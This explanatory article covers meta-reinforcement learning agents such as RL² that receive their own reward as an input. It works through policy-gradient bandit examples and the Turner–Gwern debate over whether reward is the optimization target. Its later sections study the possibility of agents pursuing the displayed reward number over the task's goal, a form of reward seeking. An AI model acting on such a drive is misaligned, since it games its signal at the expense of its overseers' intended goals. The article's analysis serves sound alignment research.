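# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that receive reward as an observation

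## How these agents are built and trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated robot, a row of slot machines) is its *environment*. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. Interaction is usually divided into *episodes*, such as one game or one attempt at a maze. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, normally with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

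In most reinforcement learning systems, the training algorithm uses the reward to update the network's weights, but the network does not receive the reward as an input. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent is trained on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Some of these agents receive the reward from their previous step as an input. The reward still drives the weight updates, but the network can also respond to it while acting. The design alone does not determine whether such an agent ends up pursuing the number it receives or only uses it to work out what the task is.

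### Training, memory and bandits

The usual way to train a policy network is a *policy gradient* method. The agent acts for a while under its current policy. The algorithm then compares the return that followed each action with the return expected at that point, and adjusts the weights so that actions that did better than expected become more probable and those that did worse become less probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Reward shapes all of the network's weights, but the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. An agent can become very good at a game without ever observing the score. An agent whose inputs never include reward is *reward-blind*.

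A *recurrent* network can carry information from one step to the next, unlike a network that receives only the current observation. At each step it receives the observation and its *hidden state*, a list of numbers it computed at the previous step, and it computes an updated list for the next step. The hidden state changes at every step even when the weights are fixed, so it can work as a memory.

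The *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is the simplest problem in which an agent needs memory of past rewards. On each *pull*, the agent picks one of several arms, each of which gives a reward with some probability that the agent does not know. It observes only the rewards. The agent has to use some pulls to find out which arm is good and the rest to collect rewards from that arm. If the probabilities change with every new bandit, no arm is good in general, so the agent's weights cannot store which one to pick.

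### RL² step by step

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network to learn new tasks quickly. The best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari game, while a human player needed about two hours. To speed up learning, the paper proposed training the network with an ordinary, slow reinforcement learning algorithm so that a faster one would come to run in its hidden state.

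1. The procedure draws a task at random from a distribution of tasks. For the bandits, this means drawing a payout probability for each arm, anywhere between 0 and 1. For a set of small mazes, it means picking one of 1,000 combinations of layout and target position.
2. The hidden state starts afresh. At the very first step there is no previous action or reward, so the network gets zeros in their place.
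3. At every step the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that this action earned, and a flag that marks whether an episode has just ended. From these and the old hidden state it computes a new hidden state and a probability for each possible action. The agent acts, and the environment computes the next reward.
4. When an episode ends, another begins in the same task, and the hidden state carries over. After a set number of episodes the procedure wipes the hidden state and draws a new task. All of the agent's interaction with one sampled task is a *trial*.
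5. After a large batch of trials, a policy gradient method changes the weights so as to raise the total reward of the whole trial.

Two lines of notation hold most of this. Write oₜ for the observation at step t, aₜ for the action, rₜ for the reward that it earns, dₜ for the end-of-episode flag and hₜ for the hidden state. Then

hₜ = f(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, dₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁)

J = average over tasks of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … up to the end of the trial)

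Here f is the network, J is the quantity that training is meant to increase, and γ is a discount factor, which Duan and colleagues set to 0.99. The same r appears in both lines.

The agent used standard components. Its recurrent network was a gated recurrent unit, whose learned gates control what the hidden state keeps and overwrites. The training algorithm was Trust Region Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. A second recurrent network estimated the expected return.

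What makes the agent learn within a task is the combination of a hidden state that outlasts the episode and an objective that covers the whole trial. In the mazes the agent earned +1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall. It had two episodes in each maze, with the layout and the target in the same place both times. Thorough exploration in the first episode is expensive, but an agent that remembers where the target was can walk straight to it in the second, and training on the trial's total credits the exploration with that gain. (The trained agents did take shorter routes the second time, though some forgot the target and searched again.)

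These agents learn at two speeds. The *outer loop* slowly changes the weights across many tasks, and the *inner loop* adapts quickly within one task through the network's memory. Researchers can study the inner loop alone by testing the agent with *frozen weights*. Any improvement during a trial must then come *in-context*, that is, from the history the network has received.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) reached the same design independently in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and were completing their work when Duan and colleagues' paper appeared. They used a different gated recurrent network (a long short-term memory, or LSTM) and a different policy gradient method (advantage actor-critic). For bandits, they also gave the network the number of the current pull. They tested the trained network on 300 new bandit problems with the learning rate set to zero. Their terms can confuse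 a reader who goes from one paper to the other, because they call the whole interaction with one task an "episode" and a single pull a "trial".

Wang and colleagues also stressed that the learning procedure inside the network can differ sharply from the one that trained it, both in how fast it learns and in how it explores. So although the outer loop is designed to raise reward, we cannot infer from this what, if anything, the inner loop aims at.

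### The two jobs of reward

In the design of Wang and colleagues, the network receives the reward of its last action as part of what it observes. The same reward also goes to the outer loop, the algorithm that tunes the network's weights. Here, *reward input* means the previous step's reward as given to the network, and *training reward* means the reward that the outer loop uses to compute changes to the weights.

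These agents receive reward as an input because they do not know the task in advance, including which actions it rewards. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes this as a form of partial observability, in which the task's identity is hidden and the agent must infer it from the history of observations, actions and rewards. A *belief state* is a summary of that history that keeps everything useful for inferring the task. For a two-armed bandit with independent arms, the number of wins and losses on each arm is enough. The *Bayes-adaptive policy* earns the most reward on average when the agent must infer the task as it acts. It accepts a lower reward now if the information gained is worth more later. Successful RL² training approximates this policy.

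A recurrent network can be useful without a reward input. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) compares recurrent agents with different inputs on several families of problems. On meta-reinforcement learning, the best agents received observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode flags. On standard problems with partly hidden states, the best agents received observations and actions but not reward, although the comparison included agents that did receive it. If the goal never changes, the weights can store it, and the agent needs memory only to track the parts of the world it can't currently observe.

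| Agent | What the network receives | Does reward train the weights? | Can the agent respond to reward with frozen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, reward-blind | The current observation | Yes | No. The same observation always leads to the same action probabilities. |
| Recurrent, reward-blind | Observation, often the last action, hidden state | Yes | Only indirectly, if the observations carry some trace of what the task rewards |
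| Recurrent with reward input (RL²) | Observation, last action, last reward, end-of-episode flag, hidden state | Yes | Yes, through the hidden state |

In a bandit task, the payouts are all the agent can observe, so the last two rows differ completely. Wang and colleagues found that their recurrent agents performed at chance without the reward input.

The same reward can be low as a training signal but useful as an input. Wang and colleagues built a bandit with eleven arms in which one arm pays 5, nine pay 1, and the last pays between 0.1 and 1. The last arm's payout encodes the position of the arm that pays 5, so a payout of 0.2 means that it is the second arm. That payout adds little to the agent's total reward, but receiving it as an input lets the agent choose the best arm for the rest of the trial.

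The *displayed reward* is the number shown to the agent, and the *true reward* is the reward the task actually gave. During training the two are equal at every step, because the experimenter copies the true reward into the agent's observation. After training, an experimenter can freeze the weights and show the network any number. Most of the informative tests of these agents depend on making the two rewards differ.

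### Transformers and other relatives

These agents do not need a recurrent network. Beck and colleagues point out that any policy that takes the whole history into account would work, and many agents now use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer processes the recorded history, or a long stretch of it, directly instead of compressing it into a hidden state. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found transformers in most of the work it covered, with some use of state space models, whose running time grows more slowly as the history gets longer. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the development from RL² to the Adaptive Agent, a large transformer-based system from DeepMind.

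Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define in-context reinforcement learning by behaviour, so a recurrent policy counts if it adapts through its hidden state, and a transformer that ignores its history does not. Their test pairs the same observation with different histories and checks whether the agent's choice changes in the direction the history supports. The test can be applied to reward alone by changing only the rewards in the history.

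Some newer agents do not use reward to update their weights. Moeini and colleagues describe a large family of methods that train the network to imitate recorded actions, such as those of another learning algorithm as it improved over its lifetime. The recorded history usually includes rewards, but the weight updates come from the imitation error. RL² and its direct descendants use reward both to update the weights and as an observation, and the question of whether an agent pursues reward applies most clearly to them. With policies such as *Decision Transformer* (2021), the user specifies in advance what return to achieve, whereas an RL² agent receives only rewards it has already earned.

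### Three descriptions of a trained agent

When a trained agent improves during each new trial with its weights frozen, there are at least three ways to describe what it is doing.

The first is *reward pursuit*, in which the agent chooses actions because it expects them to raise the displayed reward, and would do so even if this meant departing from the task's goal. On this description, a maze agent walks to the target because it expects the displayed reward to rise there.

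The second description is *reward as evidence*. The agent pursues the task's goal and uses the displayed reward to infer what the goal is or how to reach it. If the reward proves unreliable, the agent gives it less weight. On this description, the maze agent is trying to reach the target, and it takes a +1 as evidence that it has found the right place.

In the third description, the agent follows a *fixed response rule* that maps recent events to actions, with no expectation or goal. The simplest such rule is "repeat after a win, switch after a loss". It does fairly well on many bandits, and training could settle on it, or on a more elaborate version, simply because it earns reward.

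Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis about why the early recurrent agents did badly on tasks unlike their training tasks. It holds that the network identifies which training task the present one most resembles and acts as if it were in that task. Such an agent would use reward as evidence, but its behavior may be no more than a stored response. A belief state doesn't show which goal an agent has either, since an accurate guess about the task is equally useful whether the goal is to make the displayed number high or to reach the target.

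Ordinary performance doesn't distinguish the three, because all of them may well predict another pull on the left arm after it pays out. A simple response rule is the easiest to separate from the others, as a task that Wang and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience shows. The agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to room A three times in four and to room B otherwise, and the other has the odds reversed. One room pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes from trial to trial. If the agent takes the action that usually leads to B, lands in A by luck, and gets a reward, a "repeat after a win" rule would choose the same action again. An agent that takes the odds into account would switch, because the other action is more likely to lead back to A. The network switched, which rules out "repeat after a win" for that agent, although Wang and colleagues suspected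 that it used a fairly simple mechanism with a well-chosen summary of the situation.

It is harder to tell whether an agent pursues the displayed reward or uses it as evidence about the goal, and a plain bandit cannot settle the question. The goal in a bandit is just to collect payouts, and the displayed reward is the only sign of them, so both kinds of agent should act alike. Their expected behavior differs only in tasks that give some other evidence of the goal. In a maze with a visible target, for example, an experimenter can display +1 in an empty corner and watch where the agent goes once it has had the chance to find out that the number is wrong.

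## What the training gradient does to a network that reads its reward

Displaying +1 in an empty corner of a maze tests weights that training has already set. The formula for the training updates is simple enough to work through by hand for a bandit with two pulls, and it shows how much training can determine what the agent pursues.

### Where the reward enters an update

The outer loop tries to raise J, the average discounted reward of a whole trial. Write Gₜ for the discounted reward from step t to the end of the trial, and Vₜ for the amount that the value network expected at that point. The difference, Aₜ = Gₜ − Vₜ, is the *advantage*: how much better than expected things went after step t. The policy gradient is then

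∇J ≈ average over trials of Σₜ Aₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. (The exact gradient also multiplies each term by γᵗ, a factor that implementations often leave out.)

Reward enters this formula in two places. One is Aₜ, where it acts as a multiplier and no gradient passes through it. The agent draws its action at random, and that draw blocks the gradient path from the weights to the reward, so the formula treats every later reward as a constant. This is why the method works even when nobody can write down the reward function. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule for computations that mix deterministic functions with random draws.

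The other place is hₜ, because the network computes it partly from the reward of the previous step. That reward is a constant too, but the network multiplies it by weights, and the update changes those weights. The effect is easiest to follow in a memory that consists of a single number:

hₜ = m·hₜ₋₁ + u·rₜ₋₁ + (terms for the other inputs)

The weight u reads the reward, and m sets how much of the old memory survives. Suppose for now that m is 0, so that the memory holds only the last step. The change to u at step t is then proportional to

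Aₜ × rₜ₋₁ × (the effect of hₜ on the log-probability of the chosen action)

The update to u, the weight on the reward input, multiplies an earlier reward, received as an input, by an advantage that counts later rewards. It moves u towards whatever response to a high reward input tends to be followed by a better-than-expected return. If the reward input is always zero, u never changes. No term in the update measures how much better the trial would have gone if the reward input had been higher.

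### Backpropagation through time

When m is not 0, the memory at step t also depends on u through every earlier step:

∂hₜ/∂u = rₜ₋₁ + m·rₜ₋₂ + m²·rₜ₋₃ + …

A good outcome on pull 50 can therefore change how the network stores a payout from pull 3. *Backpropagation through time* computes this sum by running the trial forward, keeping every hidden state, and then working backwards from each action through the states that led to it. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) explains why this method is used in tasks with hidden information: the best action depends on the entire history, and the method trains a recurrent network to summarize that history.

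In long trials, the powers of m can become very small or very large. With m = 0.9, a reward from 50 steps earlier counts for about half a percent as much as a new one, and with m = 1.1 it counts for more than a hundred times as much. *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy of stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. This biases the gradient and limits what the network can learn to remember. Wang and colleagues ran the backward pass over all 100 pulls of their ordinary bandit trials, but over only 100 steps in a visual task whose trials could last 3,600. In the visual task, no update could directly train the network to remember a reward for more than 100 steps.

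Al-Hafez and colleagues proposed avoiding the backward pass by having the policy sample the next hidden state, as it samples an action. The update then makes a memory state more probable if a good return followed it, but the gradient is noisier.

### A bandit with two pulls

Suppose a bandit has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1; otherwise the reward is 0. In each new trial, either arm is equally likely to be the better one. A trial has two pulls. The agent picks the first arm at random, then repeats it with probability w if the reward was 1 and with probability l if the reward was 0.

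| First pull | How often | Chance of repeating | Expected reward on the second pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm, paid 1 | 0.45 | w | 0.1 + 0.8w |
| Good arm, paid 0 | 0.05 | l | 0.1 + 0.8l |
| Bad arm, paid 1 | 0.05 | w | 0.9 − 0.8w |
| Bad arm, paid 0 | 0.45 | l | 0.9 − 0.8l |

Weighting each row by how often it happens gives the expected reward on the second pull:

0.5 + 0.32w − 0.32l

The gradient is +0.32 with respect to w and −0.32 with respect to l at every point, so training pushes the agent towards "repeat after a win, switch after a loss". With that strategy (w = 1, l = 0), the agent earns 0.82.

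Suppose the log-odds of repeating the first pull are b + c·r, where r is the reward input, c is the weight on it, and b is a general tendency to repeat. Both b and c start at zero, so the agent repeats half the time regardless of the first reward. If the first pull gives a reward of 1 and the agent repeats it, a second reward of 1 is 0.5 above the expected reward, and this advantage of +0.5 pushes c up. A second reward of 0 pushes c down by the same amount. After a first reward of 1, the repeated arm gives a reward of 1 again 82% of the time, so the upward pushes outnumber the downward ones. After a first reward of 0, c does not change, because it was multiplied by zero. Averaged over all cases, the gradient at the start is 0.08 for c and exactly 0 for b, so training first changes the network's sensitivity to its reward input.

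A reward-blind agent cannot tell a win from a loss, so its w and l are equal. The two terms cancel, the gradient is zero, and the agent stays at 0.5, the chance-level result that Wang and colleagues got when they removed the reward input. Trained networks can also reach the maximum. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, trained RL² on a noise-free version with ten pulls, in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. The agent pulled an arm at random, then stayed if it was rewarded and switched if it was not. It averaged 9.5 out of 10, the highest possible average.

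If the trained two-pull agent's weights are frozen and its reward display is inverted, so that it shows 0 for every 1 and 1 for every 0, the agent leaves its arm after a true win and stays after a true loss. Its true reward on the second pull falls to 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, and its displayed reward is 0.82.

With the display inverted, the good arm shows a 1 one time in ten and the bad arm nine times in ten. The network's inputs are then indistinguishable from those of an ordinary trial in which the arms have changed places. An agent that pursues reward, one that uses it as evidence, and one that follows a fixed response rule would all lose the same amount, so the loss doesn't prove that the agent wants the displayed number.

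### Adding a light

Suppose that a light comes on at the start of each trial above one of the arms, and that it marks the good arm with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. The agent's first pull follows the light. The same accounting as before now gives, for the second pull,

0.9 − 0.8q + 0.8(q − 0.1)w + 0.8(q − 0.9)l

Repeating after a win and switching after a loss still earns 0.82 for any q, while always staying with the lit arm (w = l = 1) earns 0.1 + 0.8q. The coefficient of l is negative below q = 0.9 and positive above it, so when q is above 0.9 the gradient trains the agent to repeat even after a loss.

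| Reliability of the light, q | Reading the reward earns | Following the light earns | Best policy's true reward once the display is inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A loss is nine times as likely on the bad arm as on the good one. With q = 0.95, the light gives odds of 19 to 1 that the lit arm is good. A loss cuts the odds to 19 to 9, so staying is still the better choice. The best policy therefore ignores its reward input, and inverting the display does not change the agent's actions, although its displayed reward drops to 0.14.

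This agent has the same architecture and training reward as the one misled by the inverted display, so its indifference to the reward input is not evidence that it has a better goal. A reward input affects behaviour only when it gives the agent information that it can't get elsewhere and that could change its choice.

Even below the threshold, the network may not learn to use the reward input. At q = 0.88, switching after a loss is still right, but the gradient on l is only −0.016, a twentieth of its size without the light. The gradient on w is +0.62, and because b raises the chance of repeating after both wins and losses, the network first becomes more likely to repeat after either. If training stops early, the agent could be left ignoring the reward, even though using it would improve performance slightly.

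### The best policy in general

The two-pull agent can find its best policy by counting. In trials where the first pull paid, the agent is on the good arm nine times in ten, and it repeats for that reason. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, showed that the same logic holds for any set of tasks. Let θ be the hidden task, drawn with probability P(θ), and let "past" stand for all the actions and observations so far, with reward included among the observations. A policy π then produces histories with probability

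P^π(history) = Σ_θ P(θ) · Πₜ π(aₜ | past) · P(oₜ | θ, past, aₜ)

and the value of an action is

Q^π(aₜ | past) = average under P^π of (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T), given the past and aₜ

The best policy takes, after every possible past, an action with the highest value. The network never receives θ, and nothing in its training calculates the odds of each task. It doesn't need to. Among all the training trials in which the agent has had one particular past, the tasks occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives:

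P(θ | past and new observation) ∝ P(θ | past) × P(new observation | θ, past)

Averaging the return over those trials is therefore the same as averaging over a correct belief about the task. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. Under their formula, the agent needs a separate reward input only if it can't work out the reward from its actions and other observations.

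The policy that results is the Bayes-adaptive one. The idea is older than RL² and comes from Bayesian reinforcement learning, which, as Beck and colleagues explain, turns the unknown task into a known one by enlarging the state. The enlarged state is the pair (s, b), the visible situation and the current belief about the task. The reward for an action is its average under that belief,

R⁺(s, b, a) = average of R(s, a) over reward functions R drawn from b

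and each new observation moves the agent to a new belief. In this enlarged process the future depends only on the present pair, so the best policy needs nothing from the history beyond the belief state. Planning exactly over all possible beliefs is out of reach except in the simplest problems, and RL² avoids it by training on sampled tasks.

Alver and Precup write the belief update as the old belief in each candidate situation multiplied by the likelihoods of the state transition, the observation, and the reward in that situation. In the two-armed bandit, only the reward likelihood differs between candidates, so the belief changes only in response to the reward input.

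*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) uses optimal control theory to argue that a recurrent policy's hidden state needs to hold only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. The two-pull agent with a very reliable light is an extreme case, since it can act perfectly even if it forgets its first reward.

All of this assumes that training finds the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. In the hardest bandits that Duan and colleagues tried, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 439 rewards on average, against 464 for the Gittins index, which computes the Bayes-optimal choice for such problems. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins choices, it matched the index's score. The network could therefore represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find the weights for it.

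### Trial length and discounting

With a light of reliability 0.95, the best policy ignores reward when there are two pulls but not when there are three. The agent should still follow the light on the first two pulls, since both arms are equally informative in this bandit. But two losses in a row change the odds that the lit arm is better from 19:1 to 19:81, so the agent should then switch arms on the third pull. This raises the expected reward of the third pull from 0.86 to about 0.885.

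The gain is small, but the change in vulnerability is large. Inverting the display after training makes two true wins appear as two losses. The lit arm gives two wins in 77% of trials, so the agent now abandons it in 77% of trials, and its true reward on the third pull falls to about 0.24. No falsified display can affect an agent trained with one fewer pull.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found the same kind of boundary with trained networks. One arm of their bandit always pays 0. The other has an average payout that is drawn afresh for each trial from a bell curve centred on −1, and single payouts scatter around that average. The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm n times and then keep whichever arm looks better. For a trial of T pulls, with μ the arm's true average and μ̂ the agent's estimate of it, the expected total is

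−n + average of (T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)

The −n is the reward the agent gives up by exploring, and the rest is what it earns afterwards if the arm looks good enough to keep. The best n is zero when the uncertain arm is almost never the better one, in which case the weights can store the answer. It is also zero when payouts are too noisy for the agent to learn enough in the time it has. In that case no other input supplies the missing information, and the best policy acts without it.

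When RL² agents were trained on a grid of such settings, the boundary between learning and not learning fell roughly where the formula puts it, and longer trials enlarged the region in which agents learned. Agents outside this region received their reward as input at every step but always chose the safe arm, even in trials where the other arm was better. In a grid maze, agents trained with short trials repeatedly walked to a small reward in a fixed place, while those trained with longer trials searched for larger rewards whose position varied. Agents did worse per step when tested with a trial length different from the one they had trained on. A trained agent's response to reward therefore depends on the length of its training trials as well as on the task.

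Discounting works on the same trade-off from another side. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5. Another pays 1 on every pull in 40% of trials and 0 on every pull in the rest. Trying the unknown arm first costs 0.1 on average, because it pays 0.4 instead of 0.5. If it pays 1, the agent can stay with it and gain 0.5 on the next pull, an average gain of 0.2. In a two-pull trial the balance is

−0.1 + 0.2γ

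Trying the arm is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. Below that, the best agent takes the safe arm twice, so its reward input is always 0.5 and it has no reason to respond to that input. Researchers choose γ partly to keep training stable, and the choice can determine whether an agent learns to use its reward at all. Wang and colleagues used 0.8 in two of their bandit experiments, and Lange and Sprekeler raised γ from 0.4 to 0.999 while training their bandit agents.

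The same example shows how training can get stuck. Let x be the chance of trying the unknown arm and k the chance of staying with it after it gives a reward of 1, with a return to the safe arm otherwise. The gain over playing safe is x(−0.1 + 0.2γk). If k is low, trying the arm loses reward on average, and the gradient lowers x. If x is near zero, the agent hardly ever observes the reward of 1, and k has almost no gradient. Exploration therefore increases reward only once the network responds to what it finds, which it learns only by exploring. Beck and colleagues report this as a general difficulty for agents like RL². It may explain another of Lange and Sprekeler's results. They trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on one setting, close to the boundary, where learning was the better strategy. Some explored and learned, and others never tried the uncertain arm.

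### Why training leaves the goal undetermined

Reinforcement learning theory often sets the agent's goal by definition. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, for example, makes reward part of what the agent perceives and defines the agent's goal as getting as much of it as possible, without specifying what causes the reward. We can use such a definition to score an agent, but not to predict what a trained network would do if the reward it perceives no longer matched what that reward was meant to measure.

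Write xₜ for the true reward and yₜ for the displayed reward. There are two objectives that training might be said to raise:

J_true(π) = average over trials of Σₜ γᵗ xₜ

J_displayed(π) = average over trials of Σₜ γᵗ yₜ

Because yₜ = xₜ throughout training, the two sums are equal in every trial, so J_true(π) = J_displayed(π) for every policy. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient and produce the same updates, and the same policies maximize both. Training longer, using a larger network, or examining the training scores more closely doesn't change this. A fixed response rule can also score as well as a policy that pursues either objective. In the two-pull bandit, for example, "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" is the best policy.

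Two policies also have the same J if they differ only on histories that cannot occur in training, because J averages over the histories that do occur. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about memory, noting that when a network meets a combination of input and memory state that training never produced, its behavior depends on how it generalizes.

This makes it hard to find out what an agent pursues by falsifying the reward it observes. Some false rewards produce histories that could also have occurred in training, as in the inverted bandit. Training constrains the agent's response to these histories, but the best response is the same whether the agent pursues reward or treats it as evidence, because the displayed reward was always correct in training. Other false rewards produce histories that never occurred in training, such as a maze agent standing on the visible target and receiving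 no reward. The two kinds of agent can respond differently there, but the training objective does not constrain which kind the network becomes.

The argument applies only to the objective. The architecture, the starting weights or the order in which a network learns its behaviors could still make one outcome much more common than the other, and the equations above don't show which one.

Training could break the tie if the two rewards sometimes differed. Suppose the display in the two-pull bandit (without the light) is inverted in a fraction e of training trials, with nothing to mark which ones, and let w and l now be the agent's responses to the displayed reward. If the outer loop uses the true reward, the expected second-pull reward is

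0.5 + 0.32(1 − 2e)(w − l)

If the outer loop uses the displayed reward, the inverted trials look like ordinary ones with the arms swapped, and the expected displayed reward is 0.5 + 0.32(w − l) for any e. At e = 0.2, training on either reward favours repeating a choice after a displayed win, though the effect is weaker with the true reward. At e = 0.5, the display carries no information about the arms, so training on the true reward gives the agent no reason to respond to it. At e = 0.7, training on the true reward teaches the agent to switch after a displayed win, while training on the displayed reward teaches it to repeat.

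## Arguments over whether such an agent pursues reward

The training objective doesn't determine what a reward-reading network pursues, so much of the discussion has been about what training is likely to produce. The best-known argument against reward pursuit comes from Alex Turner, who researches AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

### Turner's thesis

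Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a network, but that the network need not come to value reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. In his main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so the update makes it more likely to put trash away in similar situations. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates, but its training has not given it a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

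Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general, saying instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient training. *Model-free* methods learn from rewards without using a model to predict what the environment will do next. Duan et al. and Wang et al. both used model-free policy gradient methods, so their agents fall within this scope. But Turner's examples involve agents that do not receive reward as an input, and his arguments work differently for agents that do.

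One possible objection to Turner is that an agent might start to think about reward early in training and have that habit reinforced. He replied that a robot trained in a blue room could just as well form thoughts about blue walls, and nobody expects it to pursue blue walls. This reply is weaker for RL² because reward is among the network's inputs from the start and, in the two-pull bandit, training changed the network's sensitivity to reward before anything else.

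The comparison with blue walls is still partly valid, because a network can depend heavily on an observation without having it as its goal. If the wall's colour told the robot which bin to use, training would make the robot sensitive to colour, but we wouldn't expect it to seek out blue walls.

Turner also argued that training selects for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal of a maze is its only red object, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching red objects. In the same way, true and displayed reward are indistinguishable in training. Selection for reward therefore doesn't imply that the agent will pursue reward, but this is no reason to expect it to pursue the red object instead.

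Finally, he argues that a robot that wants trash put away has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would change what the robot wants. That reason disappears when the weights are frozen, because displayed rewards can no longer change them. Unlike an agent that pursued the displayed number, an agent looking for a target would still have a reason to avoid false rewards, because they would corrupt its belief state and send it to the wrong place.

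### Gwern's swapped arms

Replying to Turner in the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer Gwern argued that even if the outer loop is model-free, the network it trains may run a model-based algorithm that optimizes reward.

The argument is based on a thought experiment with two networks. One has no memory or input and only chooses between two arms. The left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0, so a simple policy gradient method trains the network to pull left. If training then stops and the rewards are swapped, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. If training resumes, the network unlearns the old preference slowly, and each later swap takes about as much training as the first.

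The other network is recurrent and receives its past rewards. Its weights are frozen, but after a swap it pulls the wrong arm only a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the other arm. Gwern argues that its hidden state holds the equivalent of a Bayesian belief about whether a swap has happened, and that five failures are enough evidence to outweigh the low prior probability of a swap. On this account, the outer loop has produced an inner learner whose target is reward.

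The recurrent network will switch this quickly only if its training trials included swaps. Suppose the better arm pays 1 three times in four and the worse arm once in four, with a fixed chance that they swap before each pull. A win triples the odds that the current arm is the better one, a loss divides them by three, and the chance of a swap moves them slightly back towards even. The arms are equally informative, so the best policy is always to pull the one more likely to be better. After a long run of wins, the number of losses in a row that should make the agent switch is:

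| Average frequency of swaps in training | Losses in a row before the best policy switches |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 pulls | 2 |
| Once in 100 pulls | 4 |
| Once in 1,000 pulls | 6 |

If the arms never swap within a trial, the odds that the agent's arm is the better one depend only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. An agent with 30 wins and 10 losses should leave its arm only after 21 losses in a row. The bandits that Duan and colleagues used had fixed payouts within each trial, so training on them would not favor Gwern's fast switch. How quickly a network leaves an arm depends mostly on the tasks it was trained on.

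Fast switching with frozen weights proves that the network responds to its displayed reward, but it doesn't identify the process behind the response. Gwern notes that once the network has solved the task, a one-line rule could replace it. The rule keeps the last arm if the rewards in the history add up to more than five, and otherwise changes arms. In practice, it would have to count only recent rewards and start again after each switch. In the example with a swap every 100 pulls, a simple counter does nearly as well as the full belief calculation. The counter goes up by one after a win, to a maximum of four, and down by one after a loss, and the agent switches arms when it reaches zero. An observer who saw only the choices would struggle to distinguish this counter from a network that represents the possibility of a swap.

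Gwern adds that if another input showed which arm gives reward, the recurrent network would learn to use it and could switch arms without a failed pull. Gwern counts this as optimizing reward too. But if that input were always right, the network could ignore its reward input, like the two-pull agent with a very reliable light, and it would then not be pursuing the displayed reward.

Gwern and Turner mean different things by optimizing reward. Gwern means choosing actions that earn a lot of reward as conditions change, while Turner means preferring reward to completing the task. In a bandit, collecting payouts is the task, so the swapped arms cannot show that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. They do show that a model-free outer loop can produce a network that adapts to new payouts by itself, which Turner's robot example doesn't address.

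### Turner's replies

Turner and Gwern had already argued over AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Turner accepted that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search scored by the reward itself. He denied that AlphaZero does this, because its search relies on the network's learned estimates of how good each position is. Such a system might optimize something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replied that a long enough search reaches finished games and corrects the estimates. Such programs also give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, as one would expect if they were optimizing the result rather than a proxy for it.

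In the same exchange Turner said that his essay had analysed only the model-free case, but that its lesson applied more widely. An RL² network has no built-in search, and it receives rewards only for actions it has already taken. To meet Turner's criterion, someone would have to show that the network's weights had come to implement a search that scores options by expected reward. Gwern's criterion is easier to meet, because the network only has to adapt to the swap.

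In December 2025, on his website TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. He had argued that agents are unlikely to make reward their goal because they know nothing about it early in training, when their main goals form. He now accepts that this fails for language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. The argument also fails for RL² networks. They usually start from random weights and have no concepts, but training can reinforce their use of the reward input from the first update.

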